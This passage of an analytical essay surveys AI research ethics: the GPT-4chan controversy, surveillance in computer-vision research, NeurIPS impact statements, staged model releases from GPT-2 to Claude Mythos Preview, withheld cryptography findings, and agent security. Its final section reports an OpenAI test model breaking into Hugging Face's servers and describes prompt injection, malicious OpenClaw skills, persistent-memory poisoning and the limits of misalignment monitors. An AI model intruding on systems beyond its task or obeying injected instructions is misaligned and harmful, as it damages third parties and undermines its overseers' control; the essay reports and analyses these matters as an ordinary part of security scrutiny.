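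Papasavva and Zannettou, who had helped build the dataset, both signed. Signing was consistent with that work, because publishing a record of what people wrote is different from impersonating them. But as Kurenkov observed, anyone who wanted to build a hate-speech bot could still download their data.

The letter had no formal force. Hugging Face had already removed the model, the video had more than 140,000 views, and users of Hacker News and Reddit's machine-learning forum had mostly responded well to the project. Some researchers disliked both what Kilcher had done and the letter. Dustin Tran, of Google's AI research group Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment but said that condemning a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour." Kilcher condemned the transphobic abuse that Oakden-Rayner received for her criticism.

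The signatories admitted that AI researchers had no settled norms for releasing language models. They could still apply the older rule that scientists don't experiment on people without consent. Kilcher's supporters answered that this rule doesn't cover a YouTube prank, but few questioned the rule itself.

### Papers, patents and people called "objects"

Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, helps cars avoid pedestrians and police pick a face out of a crowd. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues tried to measure how much of the research contributes to surveillance. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they collected more than 19,000 papers presented at a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

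404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* describes the method used in a 2023 draft. The researchers read 100 papers and 100 patents that cited them, and recorded what kind of data each was meant to extract. They then listed words associated with surveillance and used a program to search the remaining documents for those words.

In the sample they read, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people. In the draft, only 1 percent dealt solely with things other than people. The number of papers linked to surveillance-enabling patents increased fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the institutions that produced the most such work.

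Kalluri and colleagues also looked at how researchers describe people. In papers on "object detection," the objects often include people, and The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that this allows documents "to avoid direct mention of targeting humans." Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that the word "object" makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. Kalluri said patent lawyers had made a concerted effort to establish that "object" could mean a human.

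The word "object" also has an innocent explanation, since the same program may find cars, dogs and people, and a programmer needs one term for all of them. A convention can hide something even if nobody adopted it for that purpose, and the study's evidence on wording better supports the claim that this convention hides something than the claim that anyone meant it to. The effect resembles Sykes and Matza's denial of the victim, except that a student who learns to write "object" in a first course on computer vision has no offence to excuse.

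The headline figures need careful interpretation. A sample of papers cited in patents excludes all other papers, which may be less concerned with people. A fivefold rise in the number of papers may partly reflect growth in the field's total output, although Trinity College Dublin reports that the subject matter also shifted towards humans and their behaviour. A company that files a patent may also never build the product it describes.

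The largest difficulty is the definition of surveillance. A system that makes a car brake for a pedestrian extracts data about a human, but few people would call it surveillance. Luca Soldaini, another of the researchers, replied that such cars record passers-by without their consent and that police have requested the footage. His point is fair, but the same reasoning would count almost any camera in a public place as surveillance.

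Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, used a narrower definition and got a very different number. They counted only papers on six tasks: recognizing faces, following a person from one camera to another, recognizing actions, recognizing emotions, counting crowds and detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system. They found about 14,000 such papers among roughly 260,000 on computer vision from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5 percent, and the share hardly changed during that period.

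Acharya and colleagues call their estimate conservative. They left out general methods such as object detection, which have uses besides surveillance, and such general-purpose tasks appeared in about half of the papers from 2019. Their program also identified each paper's task from its title and abstract, so it would have missed some surveillance papers if Kalluri and colleagues are right that authors write "object" when they mean "person." The share of vision research that contributes to surveillance therefore depends mostly on how one counts the general methods, whose inventors can truthfully say they weren't working on surveillance.

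### Responsibility before and after one's own step

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI. The interviewees included employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven open-source contributors, and all but one were men. Nearly everyone acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought that dealing with it was somebody else's job.

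Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. They give the example of a power plant whose cameras detect intruders. The detection method may begin in an academic paper. Other programmers turn it into a free, pretrained model, and a contractor later adapts that model to the plant's equipment. Each of them can do good work without speaking to the others.

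People at the start of the chain from research to application said their work was too general to have consequences of its own. An academic who had found a better way to train models called its applications "potentially endless" and said it added no new ways to abuse machine learning. Another participant said he was not even like a gun maker, because he made the equipment that makes pipe and somebody else had turned the pipe into a barrel.

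One engineer assigned responsibility both to the people whose work he built on and to those who would use his. He had assembled a translation demo from existing components, and said his team was "not taking the full responsibility" for the underlying framework because others had built it. If the translations were biased, he expected the next engineer to know about the problem, and he placed the final responsibility on the client who put the system to use.

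People near the end of the chain could see who their customers were, but some preferred a little distance from them. The technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for the defence industry said that programme managers acted as a "buffer," which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects." He thought engineers like him shouldn't talk to customers at all.

Dividing work this way makes sense because nobody can foresee every use of a general training method, and a company in which every programmer investigated every customer would finish very little. The arrangement fails when nobody has the job of asking how the work will be used. One participant said that no one had given him time to think about responsible AI, so he didn't. Other teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors. A university researcher said that conference audiences didn't ask what ethical steps he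 had taken and "usually they just want to see your result."

Widder and Nafus did not think the translation engineer was trying to excuse himself, although these statements sound like the denial of responsibility in Sykes and Matza's list. He began the interview by apologizing that his project was too simple to interest anyone studying ethics. He doesn't seem to have felt he was breaking any norm, because he had learned to see the question as someone else's job.

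The interviews can't show how common this attitude is, since Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts and participants' acquaintances. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster lists modularity among four common barriers to responsible AI, but she reviews existing literature rather than testing the claim anew. The software may also be less modular than the engineers' view of their responsibility implies. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity needed to isolate a failure and correct it easily.

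Some participants did act on concerns about how others might use their work. One team, whose software could detect faces in pictures, removed parts that would have made it too easy to build a system that identified people by their faces. The participant from that team admitted that a determined person could still train such a system, but it would take more work.

### The impact statements of 2020

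NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tried to make every author consider such questions. In 2020 it required each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering "both positive and negative outcomes." Reviewers could also refer papers to a separate group of ethics reviewers. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement didn't apply to them, and the conference said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

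In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. Roughly 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable." The longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy consumption in detail.

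Impact statements averaged 166 words for the 96 papers mainly about computer vision and 223 for those on language processing, even without the GPT-3 paper. The word "surveillance" occurred 79 times in the whole collection, so at most about 4 percent of the statements used it. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because most NeurIPS papers aren't about vision, and "privacy" occurred 403 times.

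Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely, since word counts reveal little about what authors argued. Privacy came up in 58 of them, sometimes as a benefit and sometimes as a danger. Some authors named a specific risk in their own work. For example, one group warned that making AI hardware cheaper could worsen "heavy surveillance." Others listed only benefits, or asserted that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research." One team wrote that its method merely improved on existing ones, so it was unlikely to help people misuse technology "already available to anyone."

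This version of the already-available argument suits academic research particularly well, because nearly every paper improves a little on the last one. Nearly every author can therefore say that their own contribution changed nothing important, even though they usually claim elsewhere in the paper that the improvement matters.

Many authors spent little time on their impact statements. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. Ashurst and colleagues report that the vast majority spent less than two hours on their statements, and just under half spent less than one. But some supporters of the requirement said thinking about the question was the most valuable part, and 16 percent of respondents had sought outside help.

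Even a brief, grudging impact statement was more than most influential papers had offered before the requirement. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and another leading conference, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. The papers mostly justified their work by its performance, efficiency, novelty and ability to generalize. Fifteen percent connected the project to a need in society, and 1 percent mentioned that it might do harm. In 2020, with the requirement in place, nine in ten papers at least attempted a statement.

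No one knows whether the statements changed anyone's research. Ashurst and colleagues thought a one-year trial with little guidance for authors was too short to judge. They blamed the results partly on incentives, since an author gained nothing by writing a thoughtful statement and risked drawing attention to a problem.

NeurIPS dropped the separate section in 2021. Its programme chairs, who included Percy Liang, said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Their new checklist on responsible research included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. This question was clearer than the old requirement because it covered only harm. But authors could now choose where to discuss harm, and anything they wrote counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page, but authors could use it for more results instead.

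### Why only one of them drew a letter

On one view, the field treated Kilcher's work and surveillance research differently because Kilcher broke an existing scientific rule against deceiving people, while researchers who publish more accurate ways to find people in video usually deceive no one. It would then be odd to condemn thousands of researchers for work that met every standard of their profession. But this doesn't explain why the profession had no standard for research that others use to watch people.

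Some specialists may never have considered misuse. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to look for medicines, admitted that they had never thought of using it to design toxic chemicals until they prepared a talk for a conference on chemical and biological threats. Yet they were experts on toxicity, and their method depended on predicting it. Vision researchers, who are further removed from the people their work affects, could easily have overlooked misuse too.

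GPT-4chan was also highly visible. Its sole maker had announced in a video what he was doing, and anyone could read the slurs. But when a city's cameras misidentify a man, no one can say which of the many papers behind the software led to the error. The researchers will probably never hear of him, and he probably doesn't know that their papers exist.

Money may have mattered too. A third of the NeurIPS papers in 2020 had authors from both universities and companies, and Microsoft heads the list of institutions whose vision research led to surveillance patents. Unlike condemning Kilcher, a campaign against face recognition might have cost some of the signatories' employers a line of business. This doesn't show that money kept researchers quiet. Acharya and colleagues found that surveillance tasks made up 4 to 8 percent of vision research in most parts of the world, including China, the United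 States and the European Union, so interest in surveillance doesn't depend on any one government or group of companies.

Tran's complaint about "pitchfork behaviour" raises the question of whether Kilcher's status affected the response. Kilcher was an independent researcher with his own audience, and he had often mocked AI ethics researchers. People presumably found it easier to sign a letter about him than about a senior colleague. The closest comparison is with academics who had also trained models to generate hate speech, in order to improve its detection, and who faced no such letter. But Kurenkov, who lists several of their papers, notes that none of them released such a model. The academics differed from Kilcher in both conduct and standing, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the different response.

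Researchers also disagree in good faith about surveillance, but not about flooding a forum with abuse. A program that counts crowds can help the police watch a protest or help a stadium prevent a crush. Face recognition sorts family photographs, and the Chinese government reportedly uses it to monitor 13 million Uyghurs. A researcher can believe, without making excuses, that the benefits are greater or that legislators should decide who may use such tools.

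Disagreement is probably not the main reason for the silence, though, because little of the argument is in writing. In 2020 authors had unlimited space to explain why better tracking was worth the risk, but most wrote a short paragraph. Widder and Nafus's participants seldom defended the harmful uses of their work on the merits, and said instead that the decision belonged to a client, a manager or whoever came next. Birhane calls what her group found "normalised surveillance," but the finding doesn't fit Vaughan's account of a standard that slipped, because there is little sign that computer vision ever had a stricter one.

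One of Widder and Nafus's participants, the only woman among them, did object. A client had asked her company to analyse video of garment workers, and called the job "object tracking." When she watched the footage, she saw people who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the system would report them whenever they took a break. Nobody on her team wanted the project, so they kept putting it off until the client gave up. Because they never openly refused, the company still had no rule for the next client who asked.

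## AI laboratories that delay or withhold releases, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

Unlike the engineers who kept postponing the garment-factory job without telling their client why, OpenAI announced publicly in February 2019 that it had built a language model, GPT-2, and would not release it. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word, and it could write coherent paragraphs.

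### GPT-2 in four sizes

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology." It published a much smaller version instead and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure," a phrase it took from security research. OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists the abuses it had in mind, such as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

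The February version had 124 million parameters, about 8 percent of the full model's 1.5 billion. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Its report calls this a staged release, meaning that a developer publishes a system in steps, or to selected users first, while watching its effects. But OpenAI had first said it would withhold the full model, and it adopted staged release only in May, according to MIT Technology Review. It seems to have improvised the procedure, which is understandable because AI developers had no established one to follow.

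The comparison with security research was loose, because a researcher who withholds an exploit is usually waiting for a patch, and no patch could protect the public from fake text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, says OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. In the meantime, OpenAI shared the model with selected research institutions. In August, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version it had just released, could still change the plan for the full model.

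A staged release also fails if the withheld part leaks. In 2022 Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the trained model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### One copy withheld, one published

OpenAI could not stop others from building GPT-2 themselves. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had made his own version of the full model and would soon publish it. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he wrote that training had taken around a week on Google's AI chips, and he shared his code and instructions for assembling the data. In an *Addendum* he acknowledged that his model performed "significantly worse" than OpenAI's. He also asked for arguments that might prove him wrong and promised to say "oops" if one did.

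Several people responded, including staff at OpenAI, and he decided not to publish the trained model. The argument that persuaded him was more about later models than about GPT-2. It was that some laboratory would eventually build a truly dangerous model and need time to study it, but would take that time only if it could trust others not to rush out a copy.

Leahy's decision was partly symbolic, since his model was weaker than the original and anyone with enough computing power could run his code. Respectful attention from well-known researchers may have swayed him as much as their reasoning did. But his argument doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, because people who want a norm of waiting to exist before it matters have to practise it on models that are probably harmless.

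Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they wrote that they were master's students with no prior experience in language modelling, and argued that if they could do it, an "overwhelming number" of others could too. They also argued that defenders needed access to a large language model, citing research suggesting that such models were the best tools for detecting the text they generate.

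Their first reason is the already-available argument, and they had better grounds for it than most developers because they had shown how easy it was to train such a model. Still, like Kilcher, they saved everyone else that work. Their second reason supports giving the model to people who build detectors, which OpenAI could do through its partnerships without releasing it publicly.

Their copy was also a rough test of OpenAI's fears. By November, the full-size copy had been public for more than two months, and OpenAI still reported "minimal evidence of misuse." The danger may have been smaller than OpenAI thought, and misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since people can't tell from a fake review or email which program wrote it.

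Some programmers had suspected a publicity stunt all along. The replication used roughly $50,000 worth of computing, which would not deter a government, and Microsoft had agreed in July to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The suspicion is difficult to confirm or refute because OpenAI could have made the same announcement out of concern or to attract attention. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching group fast.ai posted the day after the announcement, made the case for release but reached no conclusion on whether OpenAI should have released the model.

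Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the GPT-2 decision in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing AI forecasts to financial ones, where someone can be right about what will happen but have little chance of predicting when. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for around $20.

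### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but did not put it on sale. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

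Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations also received access, and Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits, according to the unofficial site mythos.one. The policy institute IAPS calls this selective release "differential access" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

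The restriction had a clearer purpose than the one on GPT-2 because the people with early access could write patches. It also favoured large companies, including Amazon and Google, both major investors in Anthropic. A small firm that maintains hospital software was not a launch partner, though it would benefit from any patches to the operating system it used.

Outsiders had to judge the danger largely from what Anthropic told them. It published a 244-page description of the model's capabilities, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that "you can't evaluate it yourself" and thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden."

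One outside body, the UK government's AI Security Institute, got to test the model. It found a "step up over previous frontier models," with the largest gains on simulated attacks that take many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Quinn reported that the test could not show whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. It concluded in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that the improvement in writing exploits was real and large, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure about the improvement in finding vulnerabilities. The number of recorded vulnerabilities had jumped after Project Glasswing began, but so had spending on the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them too.

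Critics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, and that GPT-5.5's release had led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI's review weakens the first point because it found that Mythos Preview was well ahead at writing exploits. The second point resembles how NASA treated each shuttle's safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. A few weeks without a catastrophe are some evidence that a release was safe, but attackers may need longer to learn what a model can do.

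The podcast host Rob Wiblin publicized the danger within days of the announcement. When asked later whether the model's abilities had been overstated, he put himself at "50/50" (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). The evidence seems to support a limited early release, but not the more dramatic claims about what would have happened without one.

### One model, two sets of rules

The general public waited nine weeks for a model in the same class as Mythos Preview. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that pass high-risk requests to a weaker model. Trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic had said in April that it did not plan to sell Mythos Preview itself but hoped eventually to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale," according to WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*. The June release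 was consistent with that statement, but nine weeks is a short time to repair software around the world.

The arrangement continued with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, which are the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Vetted defenders and researchers can get help with sensitive security and life sciences work that other customers can't. OpenAI made a similar choice that month. It announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

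In 2019 OpenAI delayed a model for everyone except a few partners. The laboratories now release a model to nearly everyone but let some customers ask more of it than others, which they can do because the model runs on their own servers. Independent security testers who have good reasons for their requests but no approval are left with much the same complaint that Hartford made about refusals.

Withholding a model can also be good for business. Axios noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to persuade governments that their models were safe and investors that the companies were growing. A claim that a model is too powerful to release serves both purposes, so it needs independent evidence.

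### HAWK

Much better evidence came from cryptography. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving who sent a message. It was designed to resist quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a future standard. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened it. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

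HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No production system used HAWK, so publication put nobody at risk, and it kept a weak design from becoming a standard that would have had to be replaced on millions of computers. Cryptographers publish candidate schemes so that others will try to break them, so there was no need for the usual dispute about disclosure.

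Other people could also check the result. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack like this one runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. Anthropic could share the code, and anyone could run it to see whether it recovered the secret keys and forged signatures. Anthropic's second result was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Green thought this result was much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

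### The flaws nobody named

On November 30 Anthropic released papers on a theoretical attack against some of the new encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects US government communications and breaks other people's codes, urged an immediate move to those new methods. Its reason was a separate set of discoveries that AI laboratories had disclosed privately and would not publish.

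The warnings were confusing. A notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat," while its joint statement with two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true of a flaw that will take years to exploit. But nobody named the affected algorithms, and *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how speculation grew increasingly dire without that information. Some people feared that banks were days or weeks from exposure, and the price of bitcoin plunged.

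On December 5 the two companies confirmed that the findings were theirs. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when." They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

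The White House circulated the statement with one from the Director of National Intelligence. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a US official said, "The world is not ending."

There are good reasons to keep quiet about such a flaw. A company can patch a web server in an afternoon, but encryption is built into bank cards, phones and industrial equipment, and replacing it takes years. Publishing the method at the start of that period would help attackers more than anyone else. Defenders also know what to do without the details, because the new standards rest on different mathematics. But withholding the method leaves them unable to tell which systems to replace first.

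### The request for a pause

On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The next day, Faisal (2026) noted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed or denied the report. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

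Reuters then reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Google had paused too (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). The sources said the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a first look at significant findings. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less certain that every company had complied.

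VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. That risk is the best argument for a pause, because a pause would leave less research to steal.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but other cryptographers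 share her view of why a system can be trusted.

The two sides disagree mainly about how soon someone else would find the same weaknesses. Two American companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could follow. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones and said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If both figures are right, the pause has used up much of that lead. But the two companies have some of the world's strongest models and a great deal of computing power, so a rival with a slightly weaker model might take much longer.

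The companies' position isn't entirely consistent. Their statement cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, but the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

### Disclosure or control

On one reading, the laboratories have adopted the coordinated disclosure that hackers and software companies worked out over a decade. Project Glasswing gave defenders time to write patches, and the December statement warned the public and offered a remedy without revealing the method to attackers. Leahy hoped that laboratories would learn to wait, and even fierce competitors seem to have partly done so.

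The December case lacks the threat of publication that Schneier thought essential. Anthropic and OpenAI have set no deadline, and only they and a few officials know the weaknesses, so nobody else can publish them. The companies also reported the weaknesses to a government whose code-breakers may have reasons to use them. Nothing public suggests that the NSA has done so. The faster replacement it has called for would also make the weaknesses less useful to it, though foreign governments may find these points less reassuring than Americans do.

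The Rupture Brief concludes the opposite, that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the "private holding" of two laboratories and the officials they consult. This is a fair description of December, but "private" understates the government's role. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime." He approves of how the government handled the encryption findings, but even people who agree with him can't tell which models it stopped or why.

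The companies have more control than anyone else over access to their models. They decide who counts as a trusted partner, and an evaluator who publishes unflattering results may worry about losing access. The 2021 Stanford report suggested having a neutral "staged release board" choose early users, partly to remove that worry. Such a board could ask why one hospital got access and another didn't, even if its members didn't know how to break a cipher.

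Outsiders can verify much more in some cases than in others. Anyone can now run GPT-2, and cryptographers could test the HAWK attack themselves. For Mythos Preview, outsiders have the British institute's tests and the flaws that partners have since patched. They can also use Fable 5, but its safeguards hide the abilities that worried Anthropic most.

The December findings are nearly impossible to check. The best outside confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery "new" and "valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). But the NSA had briefed the centre, and Whitehouse did not say whether the centre's own experts had reproduced the result. Outsiders can at least test whether the companies' public websites have switched to the new encryption by mid-2027.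 The companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of each finding now, which would not reveal the method but would let them prove later that their account hadn't changed.

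## AI agents: known flaws, repeated incidents and safety culture

A laboratory that withholds a model from the public still runs it on its own computers. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the site where hobbyists share uncensored models. The break-in happened during a test, so no decision about release could have prevented it. Prevention depended more on OpenAI's safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on signs of danger.

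The model was running as an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running commands, browsing websites or sending messages. Agents have a well-known flaw called prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, email or file as if they came from its user.

### A known flaw and no disaster

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were going through what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his essay with approval. Rehberger points out that language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker supplies some of the text, yet companies let model output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies relax their checks or stop asking a person to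 approve each action because "it worked last time." Rehberger says they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

Willison had the same worry. He wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

A good safety record is even less reassuring for agents than it was for the shuttle, because agents face attackers who deliberately look for weaknesses, whereas the danger to the shuttle's joints was hot gas. A year with few attacks may only mean that thieves had easier ways to make money, and that can change quickly once agents control something worth stealing.

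The standard that slipped is harder to identify. NASA had a written rule that no gas should touch the rings, whereas AI companies knew about prompt injection before they sold agents to the public, which looks more like accepting a risk at the outset. Security engineers have an old rule that a program should not trust input from strangers, but an agent that reads its user's email breaks that rule by design. Rehberger's claim about human oversight comes closest to Vaughan's account. Researchers could check it against old manuals and default settings, which record the actions that once needed a person's approval.

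The companies' best reply is that they don't rely on the model alone. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a separate system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns in the guide that monitoring "can miss issues" and advises developers to keep human approval, so it isn't telling them that the output is reliable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a test, devised by OpenAI after the break-in, in which a model's tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product.

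Several imperfect safeguards may well add up to a reasonably safe product, which answers part of Rehberger's charge. But OpenAI measured how often an agent misbehaved with no attacker present, and an attacker who fails 99 times can try again. The reply also relies on people continuing to approve actions, a check that Rehberger says they drop.

### OpenClaw

Hobbyists quickly gave agents a great deal of access. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, became very popular in early 2026. *ClawdPwned*, a study of its add-ons, reports that OpenClaw had more than 141,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers star projects they like. Thousands of people had connected OpenClaw to their workplace chat, personal data, financial accounts and social media.

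The security company Palo Alto Networks warned about this access in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. An agent that handles someone's messages reads them after the messaging app has decrypted them, so the app's encryption doesn't protect them from the agent. The agent might also trust a stranger's message as much as one from the user's family. Because OpenClaw has a lasting memory, a harmful instruction could still influence it a week later. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its description of the access is hard to dispute.

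Someone who connects an agent to his bank account is mostly risking his own money. If he connects it to his messages, he also puts at risk the friends and colleagues who wrote many of them and who probably don't know that a program is reading them.

Criminals soon targeted OpenClaw's add-ons, called "skills." ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 harmful skills between January 27 and February 1, on GitHub and on ClawHub, the project's official directory. Criminals disguised the skills as useful tools, such as automated cryptocurrency traders, and included convincing instructions that tricked people into installing malware. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports that one harmful skill appeared on ClawHub's front page before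 its removal.

These attacks only partly support Rehberger's warning. They worked by fooling the user, as fake downloads have done for decades, and didn't need an agent to obey hidden text. But the agent gave thieves more to steal, since compromising it might let them reach everything its owner had connected to it.

The maintainers responded within weeks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they arranged for skills to be scanned with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. ClawHub now automatically approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily in case somebody has altered a harmless one. The maintainers cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet," because a cleverly hidden prompt injection could still get through. They also promised to publish a security roadmap and a threat model, which sets out the attacks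 they expect.

Criminals kept trying to exploit skills, and in June Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, described some that made money for their creators in new ways. By then the maintainers were also working with the chipmaker Nvidia to analyse every skill and document what it does.

This was a candid response from a young project, although the victims were its own users, who could complain or leave. OpenClaw's standard doesn't seem to have slipped, because the program was meant to have wide access from the beginning. Its security documentation already warned about skills, but a warning leaves the decision to the user, and a beginner who finds a skill on the front page of the official directory will probably assume somebody has checked it.

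### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

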